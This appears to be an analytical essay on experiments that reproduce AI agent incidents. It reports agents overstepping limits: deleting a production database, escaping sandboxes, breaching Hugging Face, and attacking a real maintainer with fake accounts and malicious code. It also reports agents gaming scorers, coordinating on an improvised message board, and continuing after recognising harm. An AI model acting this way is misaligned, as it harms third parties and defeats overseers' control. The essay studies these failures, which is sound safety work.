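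With the hazard present, GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 18% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19%, GPT-5.6-sol in 25%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 31% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 33%. In the control sessions, no model caused harm more than 1% of the time. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 incident sessions and 1 of 549 control sessions.

The researchers use Fisher's exact test to decide whether a single rebuild supports its report. Suppose that harm occurs in 7 of 15 incident sessions and in none of 15 controls. If the hazard made no difference, the seven harmful sessions could have fallen anywhere among the 30. The p-value is the probability that all seven would land in the incident group by chance, which is about 1 in 300. The test is one-sided because the report's claim is that the hazard increases harm.

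With one control, three runs of a single model are too few to pass the test. Even if the model causes harm in all three incident sessions and in none of the three control sessions, the p-value is exactly 0.05, and the researchers require a lower value. They therefore combine the results from all five models for their main verdicts, so a verdict of "supported" doesn't apply to each model separately.

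Running many tests also risks false alarms, because about five in 100 tests could pass by luck even if no hazard had any effect. The researchers use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and raises each according to its rank and the number of tests. It aims to keep false alarms to at most 5% of the positive results on average. Harm in 4 of 15 incident sessions and none of 15 controls gives a p-value just under 0.05, so that result would fail after the correction.

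The researchers call a rebuild "supported" if its corrected p-value is below 0.05, and "suggestive" if the incident condition produced some harm but the result missed that threshold. They found 32 rebuilds supported and 23 suggestive. Another 51 produced no harm in the incident condition, and two had no control. Their headline figure of 89% reproduced also counts harm they obtained later, with other models or revised rebuilds.

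The "suggestive" label can be too cautious. If harm is impossible in the control, a single harmful incident session shows that the hazard has some effect, and only the size of that effect remains uncertain. But a few reckless runs without harm can't prove that no agent could cause harm in a control. Harm did occur in the controls of six rebuilds, mostly in two about online shopping.

Three runs per model is few, so Wang and colleagues reran 15 of the rebuilds 30 times each with GPT-5.6-luna. Every rebuild that had produced harm did so again, and the others again produced none. The rates were less stable, as with an agent that edited a wiki without approval in 1 of 3 original sessions and 12 of 30 later ones.

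Differences between rebuilds explain 75% of the variation in harm rates, and average differences between models explain only 2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends mostly on the task and environment. That is fair overall, but two models with similar averages can still behave very differently in a particular rebuild, as in the Replit case.

### Why the agents took the harmful step

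The researchers took the rebuilds that each model had failed most often, between 7 and 11 per model, and changed one element at a time to see what would have made the agents behave differently. Most of these rebuilds had no attacker. Some changes applied only to rebuilds that had a suitable rule or a safe way to finish the task.

| Change | Harm rate, lowest to highest of the five models |
|---|---|
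| None | 85–98% |
| A neutral note after each tool output | 83–98% |
| A note that states the hazard | 58–82% |
| A note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2–62% |
| The user's message repeats the rule | 67–80% |
| The environment offers a safe way to finish | 67–100% |
| The task names that safe way | 17–60% |

In the Replit rebuild, the full warning states that the tests drop the production database. The neutral note is just as long but doesn't mention the hazard, so the extra text alone can't explain the improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions with the full warning, but in 58% when the note left out the consequence. Repeating a rule helped much less, which fits Lemkin's experience with his eleven warnings.

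If a warning prevents the harmful action, that doesn't prove that ignorance caused the original action. A driver who already knows the speed limit may still slow down at a sign that announces a speed camera. Similarly, an agent may have had the relevant fact in its history without acting on it. GPT-5.6-sol reviewed 164 harmful transcripts from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and found that a tool output had already shown the hazard in 64 of them. In all 64, the agent acted without first naming it as a hazard.

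The researchers also studied individual decisions by cutting 208 harmful sessions at the first harmful step. They had the same model choose that step again five times with the history unchanged and five times after each of several edits. The edits included removing the task's request for the step, repeating a rule, deleting a third party's text, and putting a warning in the first or last tool output.

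An edit counted as identifying a cause only if it at least halved the rate of harmful choices, the 95% confidence intervals for the rates with and without the edit did not overlap, and a neutral note in the same place did not have the same effect. With five choices in each condition, the intervals are separate only when harmful choices fall from five to none, which is a much stricter requirement than halving.

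At least one edit met this standard in 118 of the 208 sessions. In 63 sessions, removing the task's request for the step, or the pressure to take it, was enough. This is partly to be expected, since an agent is less likely to do something that nobody asks for, but it suggests that these agents were following their task rather than pursuing a goal of their own. In 53 sessions, a warning in either place was enough. The researchers conclude that the agent "never saw the hazard", but "never recognised" would be safer because the evidence was often already in the history.

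They classify another 42 sessions, mostly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, as ones in which the agent saw the hazard and acted anyway. A session qualified if the model repeated the harm in at least four of five choices and no edit could meet the standard. But a warning that reduced the harmful choices from five to one would have failed that standard, so some of these agents may have responded to a warning.

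These edits test decisions that current models made in the rebuilds. They don't show why Replit's agent acted as it did, because the experiment doesn't include that agent's history.

### How much depends on the builder

Two builders can turn the same report into different experiments. To see how much this matters, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol rebuild 11 incidents from their records without seeing the existing versions. Ten of the rebuilds passed their checks. Gemini 3.5 Flash then caused harm in 11 of 30 incident sessions in the rebuilds and 11 of 33 in the existing versions, and it caused no harm in any control.

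Those pooled rates are close, but in 5 of 11 cases the incident repeated in one version and not the other. Chance could explain some of these differences, since a rebuild with a true harm rate of 30% produces no harm in three runs about a third of the time. It probably doesn't explain most of them, because 12 of the 15 rebuilds in the longer reruns with GPT-5.6-luna had harm rates of either zero or at least 90%, and three runs are usually enough to tell such rebuilds apart.

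The method is therefore better at estimating how often current agents fail across many incidents than at judging a single report. Anyone citing the Replit result as an explanation of the Replit deletion is relying on one builder's reconstruction. Wang and colleagues list the disagreement among their limitations. For reports that leave out what led up to the harm, they suggest filling in the missing context in many plausible ways and running every version. The same approach would help here, because a result that held across ten reconstructions would depend much less on any one builder's guesses.

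The review process is strict but still lets errors through. In a test on 26 builds, the reviews and automatic checks rejected all 8 faulty builds and 11 of the 18 sound ones. A false rejection mainly causes delay, since the builder gets up to three attempts at a repair. Rejecting all 8 faulty builds is encouraging, but with so few cases, the process could still miss up to about a third of them in general. A Claude agent decided which builds were faulty, so the test also depends on that agent's judgement.

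Wang and colleagues found some faults in their own finished rebuilds:

- Seven rebuilds, five of them supported, had no control that differed only in the hazard. Part of the measured effect may come from the other differences.
- In two supported rebuilds, a malicious mail server copied every message, so any email the agent sent counted as harm. These results show more about the server than about the model.
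- Four rebuilds contained a sentence about scoring or a deadline that was missing from the reports. Without it, harm occurred in 27 of 57 sessions, compared with 27 of 59 with it, so the sentence seems to have made little difference.

The source material also needs checking. Of the 253 incident records, 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name, and two others conflicted with their sources. In one, according to a headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. A reproduction based on that headline would have tested an explanation already known to be wrong.

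A model may also have read about a famous incident during training and learned to avoid the mistake. Wang and colleagues showed three models the opening of each rebuild, and the models identified the right incident for only 12 of the 108. Those 12 were supported or suggestive about as often as the rest (7 of 12, against 48 of 96). A model might still have learned from an incident it can't name.

Even a flawless rebuild shows only how the models tested in it behave. When the researchers later tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 63 of the rebuilds, it caused harm in 12% of incident sessions, while the five original models ranged from 15% to 35% on the same set. Lemkin's agent used Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack, and neither was among the models tested.

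Wang and colleagues reply that anyone can rerun a rebuild on a model that a report names. If Claude Sonnet 4 is still available, experimenters could use it to rerun the Replit rebuild, since heise online identifies it as the model apparently in use at the time. They would also need Replit's own system prompt and tools, because the same model may ask for permission in one product and run the tests in another.

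## What did the reproductions of the Hugging Face incident show, and where did they differ from it?

The Hugging Face intrusion left much better records than the Replit deletion. OpenAI published a technical report on it, and two investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, do much of the reading, and they warn that it made mistakes. Even so, anyone can now check a reproduction of this incident against a detailed account.

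### The incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit a software flaw. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet access, but all could install software through the same package server.

The behaviour had begun in May, during training. One agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files it couldn't reach, so it tried to get online through the package server and left a file there. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein file and left a note asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and by late May some had reached the internet through the server. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

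In early July, agents overloaded the server and OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages. Testing resumed on July 7. An agent with an impossible task soon noticed that other agents were using the new server and asked them for ideas. This request grew into a message board where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet. Between July 11 and 13, about 700 agents took part in an attack that breached parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

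Accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In July, Fortune (2026) reported from Hugging Face's post-mortem that they were looking for answers to the benchmark. OpenAI's August report likewise says they were trying to find solutions online. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct answers within hours of founding the board. The agents believed that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't exploited the intended flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI wasn't actually using a scorer that read transcripts.

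An AI classifier labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators didn't check these labels closely, so the accounts may differ more in emphasis than in substance. The difference still matters for a reproduction, because the experimenter has to decide what the agent will find if it breaks in.

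### The conditions on record

Many of the tasks were impossible, or close to it. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the tasks can't be solved with the intended flaw. That could be consistent with only 22% never having been solved, since an agent can sometimes get the correct answer another way.

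OpenAI had also reduced its safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests in its products and used a lighter system prompt. Agents were still clearly told that they had to use the intended flaw and would fail if they used anything else.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares don't show which model was more inclined to attack, because they also depend on how many agents OpenAI launched on each model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and part of that training took place while the earlier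 message board was in use.

Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the model that did most of the damage. Wijk and colleagues couldn't query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. The company has since locked away the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Reproductions therefore have to use a substitute.

### Four behaviours, rebuilt separately

OpenAI reduced the incident to four steps in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) built a separate environment for each step, with imitations of OpenAI's internal services. They ran nine publicly available models 64 times each in every environment, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the behaviour occurred. Many of their detailed results concern GLM 5.2 and GLM 5.3, models from the Chinese company Z.ai.

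| Behaviour | What the agent faced | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to shared infrastructure | A spreadsheet that needed online files, with no internet access | GLM 5.2 tried to get online through the package server in all 64 runs and left files there in 7 |
| Asking other agents for help | A missing protein file, and notes suggesting that other agents had similar ones | Models rarely asked |
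| Sharing a way around the restrictions | An impossible hacking challenge, and a board where other agents asked for internet access | GLM 5.2 reasoned about other agents 2% of the time; GLM 5.3 did so 92% of the time and often shared what it had found |
| Breaking into an outside system | An impossible hacking challenge, a board with working ways out, and a file saying that the solutions were on Hugging Face | Models attempted out-of-scope hacking at very high rates |

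The rates of misbehaviour depend on what counts as misbehaviour. In the spreadsheet environment, GLM 5.2 tried to get online in every run but left a file behind in only 11%. The attempts are better evidence about the model, but the leftover files matter to the incident because other agents could learn from them that they weren't alone.

The environments also draw on different events. The spreadsheet and the protein file come from the training runs in May, while the hacking challenges imitate the July evaluation. Each environment also supplies what an earlier step would have produced. An agent tested on whether it shares an exploit finds requests for one already on the board, and an agent tested on whether it breaks out finds exploits already available. The experiments therefore show that models can take each step when the earlier ones have already happened, but not how often a group of agents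 would go through the whole sequence unaided.

A step that any one agent would rarely take doesn't make the incident improbable, either. Suppose that one agent in 1,000 would ask strangers for help. An experimenter with 64 runs would see no requests 94% of the time. Among 10,000 agents working separately, about ten would ask, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 22,000. A single request can be enough, because other agents may find it and reply. OpenAI ran so many agents that a behaviour too rare to appear in the reproductions could still have started the incident.

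### The differences that the researchers admit

Slocum and colleagues list three important differences from the incident. First, their environments are simpler, with a much shorter route to the solution on Hugging Face. An agent with fewer things to try may concentrate on the forbidden ones, which would raise the rates of forbidden actions. Second, they ran only one live agent at a time, while a program left notes in other agents' names. Third, the notes in the protein-file environment implied that other agents had obtained files like the missing one.

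The researchers say that how often the models ask for help depends strongly on these planted notes, and that the notes are the most likely place for their reproduction to differ from the incident. In May, according to OpenAI, the agent that wrote the first request reasoned that another agent might have the file. In July, the agent that founded the new board had noticed that others were using the server, but didn't know about an earlier attempt to communicate through it. Neither published account mentions a note suggesting that a neighbour had what the agent needed. The planted notes therefore probably made asking for help more attractive than it was in the incident, yet the models still rarely asked. The number of agents, the length of their runs or the training of the internal model may explain why agents asked for help at OpenAI.

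To approximate that training, the researchers added a sentence to the system prompt saying the agent had been trained to work well with other agents whenever this would help with a shared task. Requests for help became much more common. A sentence like this can work as permission, though, because it implies that whoever runs the agent expects collaboration. The increase shows that models respond to encouragement, but it's weak evidence about what months of training do to a model whose prompt has no such encouragement.

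Some agents in the protein-file environment escaped from the experiment itself through a flaw in the researchers' commercial sandbox. They downloaded the environment's source code, read how the scoring worked and inferred that asking for help, the misbehaviour under study, would improve their score. Slocum and colleagues excluded every run in which an agent had read this code.

Discarding these runs was reasonable, since the agents may have asked for help only to please the scorer. But the agents that got this far were probably among the most persistent, and OpenAI names persistence as one of the causes of the incident. Excluding them could make the measured rate too low. The discarded runs may also resemble the July attack more closely than the runs that were counted, because in both the discarded runs and the attack, agents broke into a system to find out how a scorer worked.

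### What the models thought the task was

Models often wrote that their task was a test or an artificial exercise. Most commonly, they described it as a check on whether they would make up an answer to an impossible question. Less often they described it as a test of their abilities, and only rarely as a test of alignment.

In the 64 spreadsheet runs, GLM 5.2 expressed concern about inventing data in 47 but had reservations about hacking in only 2, and it went ahead both times. Its suspicion that it was in an honesty test might explain this difference. If a model thinks it will fail for inventing an answer, hacking its way to the real files may look like the honest option. In at least one run, GLM 5.2 tried more creative forbidden methods because it believed its ability was being tested. Slocum and colleagues accept that such beliefs probably affected their results, but don't think they are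 the main explanation.

They point out that OpenAI's agents also knew they were in an evaluation, and many recognised ExploitGym by name. This makes the reproduction more faithful in one respect. But an agent can know it's taking a benchmark and still believe the servers it reaches are real. In the laboratory, a few GLM 5.3 agents posted warnings to others that parts of the environment seemed simulated.

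### How close the hacking challenges came to the attack

The hacking challenges come closest to the July attack, but they have no results for either model involved in it. The internal model was unavailable, and OpenAI's guardrails blocked GPT-5.6 Sol from doing even the permitted part of the task. Slocum and colleagues left Gemini 3.8 Flash out of these results for the same reason.

The challenge about breaking into an outside system also builds in the early explanation of the motive. Its instructions tell the agent where the solutions are, which gives it an obvious reason to go there. In the incident, the agents had to guess that Hugging Face might hold something useful, and they could already calculate their answers. The experiment is good evidence that current models will break into a system for an answer key. The unplanned escapes from the protein-file environment are better evidence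 that a model will break into a system to study its scorer.

### Seventy agents and a message board

Wang and colleagues' ROGUE-AI method compares each rebuild with a matched control. In reproducing the Hugging Face incident, they tested only whether agents would use a channel that nobody had assigned. They ran 70 agents at once on an offline network, all using Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Half could finish their task. The other half lacked a decryption key, which a note said had gone to a different agent by mistake. A configuration file listed a shared message board, and no rule forbade messages.

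Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted a request for it. The first request came 62 seconds after the first agent started. All 35 read other agents' posts. In the matched control, the same line instead listed a read-only mirror (a copy of files that agents can't change). The board was still running, but none of the 70 agents posted on it.

This comparison shows, unsurprisingly, that agents use a board much more when they know about it. More interestingly, about a third of the stuck agents asked strangers for help without being told to. Wang and colleagues say that the configuration lists the board "as in the report", but OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues both describe agents improvising one from a package server. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether agents would make the discovery that started the incident, because it tells them about the board.

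None of the 233 agents with a key in Wang and colleagues' swarms opened the board, so nobody answered the requests. In the incident, agents freely shared discoveries, and some risked failing their own task to run an experiment for the group. The laboratory agents with keys could finish their work and had no reason to look around. That fits OpenAI's finding that agents in the incident mostly used the board to discuss tasks no model had solved, but it also means the experiment never reached the stage of cooperation.

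In another run, the researchers added a rule against messaging other workers, and 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted anyway. That is a higher share than without the rule, but this run also included a sentence about scoring that isn't in the incident report. The run shows that a rule can fail to stop agents from posting, but not whether this rule reduced the number that did.

### Why 70 agents are not 70 experiments

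Wang and colleagues report a p-value of about 3 in 10,000 for the difference between the board and the mirror. Fisher's exact test gives this value for 11 of 70 agents against 0 of 70, so the comparison apparently uses only one run of each. They ran other swarms, bringing the total with the mirror to three, but some of the others used a different model or different instructions.

The test treats the 140 agents as separate trials, but agents that share a board influence one another. Once one agent has posted a request, the others can see that posting is possible and that another agent is doing it. If the first agent had given up instead, perhaps none would have posted. The real incident shows how strong this influence can be. As the attack grew, 533 agents were active on the board, and more than 90% of them joined the attack.

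Statisticians estimate the loss of information with a correlation, ρ, that measures how alike members of the same group are. For a group of m agents:

effective number of agents = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, the 70 agents are independent. If ρ is only 0.1, they provide about as much information as 9 independent agents, and if ρ is 1, they provide as much as one. Nobody can estimate ρ from a single run per condition.

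It is safest to count runs instead of agents. With one run per condition, a perfect split between the conditions would occur by chance half the time. With three runs per condition, the chance would be 1 in 20, and with four, 1 in 70. I still expect a repeat of the experiment to favor the board, because agents can't easily post on a board they don't know about. But the figure of 11 in 35 could change a lot from one run to the next.

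Slocum and colleagues avoid this problem by running one live agent at a time with scripted notes, but they can't observe how real agents influence each other.

A third reproduction, by Gensee, covers part of the sandbox escape. Wang and colleagues didn't attempt to reproduce the escape because it depended on flaws in OpenAI's own systems. According to them, Gensee used a live agent, so a model made the decisions again. However, Gensee had no matched control, so its reproduction can show that such an escape is possible but not which condition made it likely.

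### Comparing the conditions

The table compares the incident with the two larger reproductions. Where a condition differs, the cell shows whether the difference probably raises or lowers the rate of misbehaviour compared with the incident. These are inferences, since hardly anyone has measured these effects.

| Condition | Incident | Slocum and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
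| Model | Mostly an internal research model, trained to be persistent | Nine public models: probably lowers | Claude Haiku 4.5: probably lowers |
| Training for collaboration | Yes | Unknown: probably lowers, though the added sentence raises | Unknown: probably lowers |
| Safeguards | No cyber classifiers, light system prompt | Some models kept their guardrails: lowers | Unknown |
| Live agents | Tens of thousands | One, with scripted notes from others: probably lowers | 70: lowers the chance that any agent acts |
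| Length of runs | Several days for some agents | Not stated: lowers if shorter | Not stated: lowers if shorter |
| Task | Never solved in 22% of cases | Always impossible: raises | Half the agents lack a key that another agent has: raises |
| Means of communication | A board that agents improvised | Planted notes or a ready-made board: raises | A board listed in the configuration: raises |
| Way out of the sandbox | A long chain of previously unknown flaws | A shorter chain, built in: raises | None, so not tested |
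| Reason to attack Hugging Face | Mainly clues about the scorer | Solutions in a stated location: probably raises | Not tested |

Neither reproduction can give the rate at which OpenAI's agents misbehaved, because some differences from the incident made misbehavior more likely and others made it less likely. A result is more convincing when a known difference made it less likely. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked other agents for help even though it is a weaker model than those in the incident. The high rate of hacking in the outside-system challenge is less informative about the incident because the task, the board and the easy route all encouraged it.

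### Telling the explanations apart

People have blamed the incident on impossible tasks, misaligned models, insecure systems and training for collaboration, and these explanations can all be true. One agent noted in its chain of thought that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Its decision to continue despite noting that the attack was out of scope was an alignment failure. The agent cited both the impossible task and the other agents' behavior, though its stated reasons aren't proof of what caused its decision.

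Slocum and colleagues gave every agent an impossible task, so they can't say how agents would have behaved if they could have finished. Wang and colleagues come closer to making that comparison. In their swarms, the agents without a key read the board and many posted, while no agent with a key opened it. Together with OpenAI's figures on unsolved tasks, this is fairly strong evidence that being stuck makes agents look for other channels. But it doesn't explain why they chose a forbidden one, since an agent with an impossible task can also report that it failed.

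OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The transcripts support this, since agents often recognised that they were out of scope but rarely held back. Slocum and colleagues add that publicly available models can behave similarly, so the problem isn't limited to one internal prototype. However, they didn't vary the task, so they can't separate the model's inclinations from the pressure of the task. Running the same environments with the missing file restored would show how much of the hacking depends on the agents being stuck.

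After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models compromise out-of-scope infrastructure during ExploitGym. With the system prompt and agent software from its products, the rate could fall to less than 1% of what it was with the lighter prompts used for research models. This is the most direct evidence that the research setup contributed to the incident. But the results are preliminary, and OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so nobody can tell which mattered. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments. Even if the result holds, a model that stays in scope only with the right prompt still has an alignment problem.

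The agents could reach Hugging Face only because insecure systems gave them a way out. It is less clear whether weak security also encourages agents to try. GLM 5.2 tried to get online in all 64 spreadsheet runs even though the environment had no internet access, so better security may not have prevented the attempts in the real incident.

Training for collaboration is the hardest explanation for outsiders to test. OpenAI reviewed one of the internal model's training runs and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat while the more serious kind rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the training reinforced the behaviour, but many other things changed in the model during that run, so the timing alone doesn't establish this.

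The reproductions add only hints about the role of training for collaboration. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for help without OpenAI's training, so a model doesn't need that training to ask for help. The gap between GLM 5.2 and GLM 5.3 suggests that a model's interest in other agents can change greatly from one version to the next, but these two versions may differ in many ways besides training for collaboration. A proper test would compare copies of the same model saved before and after that training, with the same tasks and no encouraging sentence in the prompt. Only OpenAI could run that test on the model from the incident.

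## Can an experiment restart the real transcript and change one fact?

Unlike the researchers who reproduced the Hugging Face incident, UK AISI had the full transcript of its own incident in July 2026 and still had access to the model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues could therefore return to a point in the real run, correct what the model got wrong, and see whether it still went ahead.

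### The incident

During a hacking exercise on a simulated network, Mythos 5 tried to get in through a real open-source project. It submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise and refused the change. In its reasoning, it described the people it was targeting as simulated.

The agent didn't think everything around it was fake. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage of the agent's reasoning in which it calls GitHub, the site hosting the project, "genuinely real". In its August *Incident Report*, AISI said it couldn't yet be certain when the agent understood it was acting in the real world.

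The most charitable explanation is that Mythos 5 attacked only because it mistakenly believed the maintainer was part of the exercise. If so, better information should have stopped it.

AISI named other conditions that may have contributed. It had given the agents open internet access and hadn't told them to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty task prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions. The restart experiments leave most of these conditions unchanged and change what the agent knows about the maintainer.

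### Editing the agent's notes

The researchers stopped the transcript when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They ran the same compaction process as in the original evaluation, which produced a summary of the task, the work so far and a ranked list of next steps. After editing this summary, they used it in two ways:

- **Resuming the task.** The model carried on for up to 50 turns, while UK AISI's version of Petri wrote the tool outputs using information from the original transcripts. Another model, Opus 5, then judged whether the attack had continued.
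- **Asking a question.** In separate runs, the researchers asked the model directly whether attacking would harm a real person, for example, or whether it was in scope.

The effect of the information is the attack rate with the clarifications minus the rate without them, as in Wang and colleagues' comparisons. If the model continued the attack because it lacked this information, the difference should be well below zero. A result near zero is harder to interpret, because the model may have understood the information and disregarded it, or may never have understood it. The direct questions help distinguish these cases, because if the clarifications change the model's answers, it can use them.

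Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 16 clarifications. Some state facts, such as that the agent is on the live public internet. Some remove details that Mythos 5 had cited as signs of a staged account. Others give the agent the conclusion, such as that the maintainer is outside the authorised targets or that the attack would affect real people. One says that this route can't lead to the flag, the hidden data the agent has to find.

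They tested nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16 in steps of two, with 25 runs per level, or 225 per model. At the levels in between, they averaged over random selections of clarifications. The design shows how much information it takes to change a model's answers or actions, but not which fact changes them. The same method could be used to change one fact with a single edit, though testing all 16 separately would take many more runs.

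### What Mythos 5 answered and what it did

Mythos 5 needed about four clarifications, on average, before it said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but its attack rate didn't fall. With all 16 clarifications in its notes, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. If the true rate in this situation were below 85%, this result would occur less than 2% of the time.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which said that the maintainers were real outsiders and told the model to undo what it had already done to them. Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs.

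Järviniemi and colleagues rightly call those three runs concerning. But the drop from 25 runs to 3 is the largest change in behaviour from any edit to the notes. It shows that Mythos 5 read its notes and usually obeyed a plain prohibition in them, so inattention to the notes as a whole can't explain why it carried on with the 16 clarifications. It also suggests that an explicit rule would have made a difference in July. Similarly, Souly and colleagues found that adding one sentence about scope sharply reduced Astra's attacks. However, the rule in Mythos 5's notes named the people under attack, so nobody could have written it before the run began.

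"Continued" covers completing a harmful action against the maintainer, attempting one, or preparing for one. A run in which the model only prepared would count, so 25 out of 25 doesn't mean 25 finished attacks. The attack rate was also so high to begin with that the clarification could have made Mythos 5 slightly more reluctant without changing the result.

### The other models

The researchers gave the same summaries to other models. Across ten of them, including Mythos 5, the model continued the attack in 42% of 2,250 runs. Models that stopped usually did not undo the earlier actions against the maintainer.

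Of the seven models in the main comparison, only Opus 5.5 never attacked. Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person.

This gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but slight at most in the other three models. The result for those other three is less secure, because a question that mentions harm may prompt a cautious answer whatever the model would otherwise have concluded.

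There is also an arithmetical reason to want a large gap. The answers and the actions come from separate runs, and at most levels the runs use different selections of clarifications. If a model attacks in a share p of cases and gives the correct answer in a share q, the two must overlap in at least:

p + q − 1

Suppose a model attacks in 60% of runs, and 90% of its answers state that a real person would be harmed. It would then both attack and recognise the harm in at least half of the cases. If only 40% of its answers state that the maintainer is real, the overlap could be zero, because the model might attack only when the notes leave it believing that the situation is simulated. Mythos 5 with all 16 clarifications doesn't have this problem, since every run starts from the same notes.

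Opus 5.5's clean record may partly reflect evaluation awareness. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed they were being tested. GPT-6 Astra is missing from the main comparison because of its simulation awareness. A clarification that the target is real can't have its intended effect on a model that thinks its tool outputs are invented.

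### Starting an attack and continuing one

Each of the other models received notes saying that it had already begun an attack, when in fact Mythos 5 had begun it. Their results show a willingness to continue the attack, but they might never have started one themselves.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published alongside UK AISI's investigation, includes replays of the real transcript with different models. From one point before the attack, Mythos 5 started it in 83% of replays, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

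At this earlier stage, Anthropic also edited the model's notes to warn that its actions could harm real people. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports the results, which appear in the table beside UK AISI's.

| When the run restarts | What the researchers added | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack (Anthropic) | Nothing | Started it in 83% of replays |
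| Before the attack (Anthropic) | A warning about harm to real people | Started it in 13% |
| During the attack (Anthropic) | Nothing | Stopped in 2% |
| During the attack (Anthropic) | Explicit evidence that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |
| Before it submitted the code (UK AISI) | 16 clarifications | Continued in 25 of 25 runs |
| Before it submitted the code (UK AISI) | 16 clarifications and a prohibition | Continued in 3 of 25 runs |

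UK AISI restarts the transcript before the code change but after the attack had begun, since the notes already record an earlier attempt to get the maintainer to run something harmful. At that stage, information about the maintainer made no measurable difference to what Mythos 5 did. A warning given before the attack prevented most of it. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* therefore overstates one finding by summarizing it as "Evidence did not change anything", which is true once the attack is under way but apparently not before.

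Anthropic calls the difference "momentum", according to Infobae. After several steps of a plan, the model's own progress notes led it to treat the plan as already approved. But the early warning and UK AISI's clarifications were worded differently, so part of the contrast could come from the wording rather than the timing. Giving Mythos 5 the 16 clarifications at the earlier point would settle that.

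The choice of restart point also affects how inevitable the incident looks. Anthropic notes that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions of any kind in only 9 of its 43 original runs. From the chosen point before the attack, the rate was 83%, and once the attack was under way, almost nothing short of a prohibition stopped it. Restarting late helps researchers learn why an agent persisted, but they have to restart earlier, where most runs may go well, to learn why it took that course in the first place.

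### Whether an edited note works like a discovery

Adding a fact to a summary is meant to simulate a run in which the agent learned that fact earlier. But an agent that had discovered that the maintainer was an uninvolved stranger might have changed its plans, and the next compaction would have recorded the new plan. The experiment changed the facts but kept most of the plan, so the edited notes describe the maintainer as out of scope and still list further steps against the maintainer among the next things to do.

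In one of the runs that followed the prohibition, Mythos 5 wrote about the contradictory statements in its notes before it attacked. A model in that position could reasonably assume that it had known the facts when it made the plan and had decided to go ahead anyway. It would then treat the to-do list as a decision it had already made, and the attack rate would overstate how often the model would attack after discovering the facts for itself.

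Anthropic's replays partly answer this objection. Its researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real, and Mythos 5 still stopped in only 5% of replays. But the model's context still included its own record of the attack. A better test of the summary method would rewrite the summary's next steps to match the new facts, or leave the summary unchanged and put the new information in a tool output, such as a reply from the maintainer.

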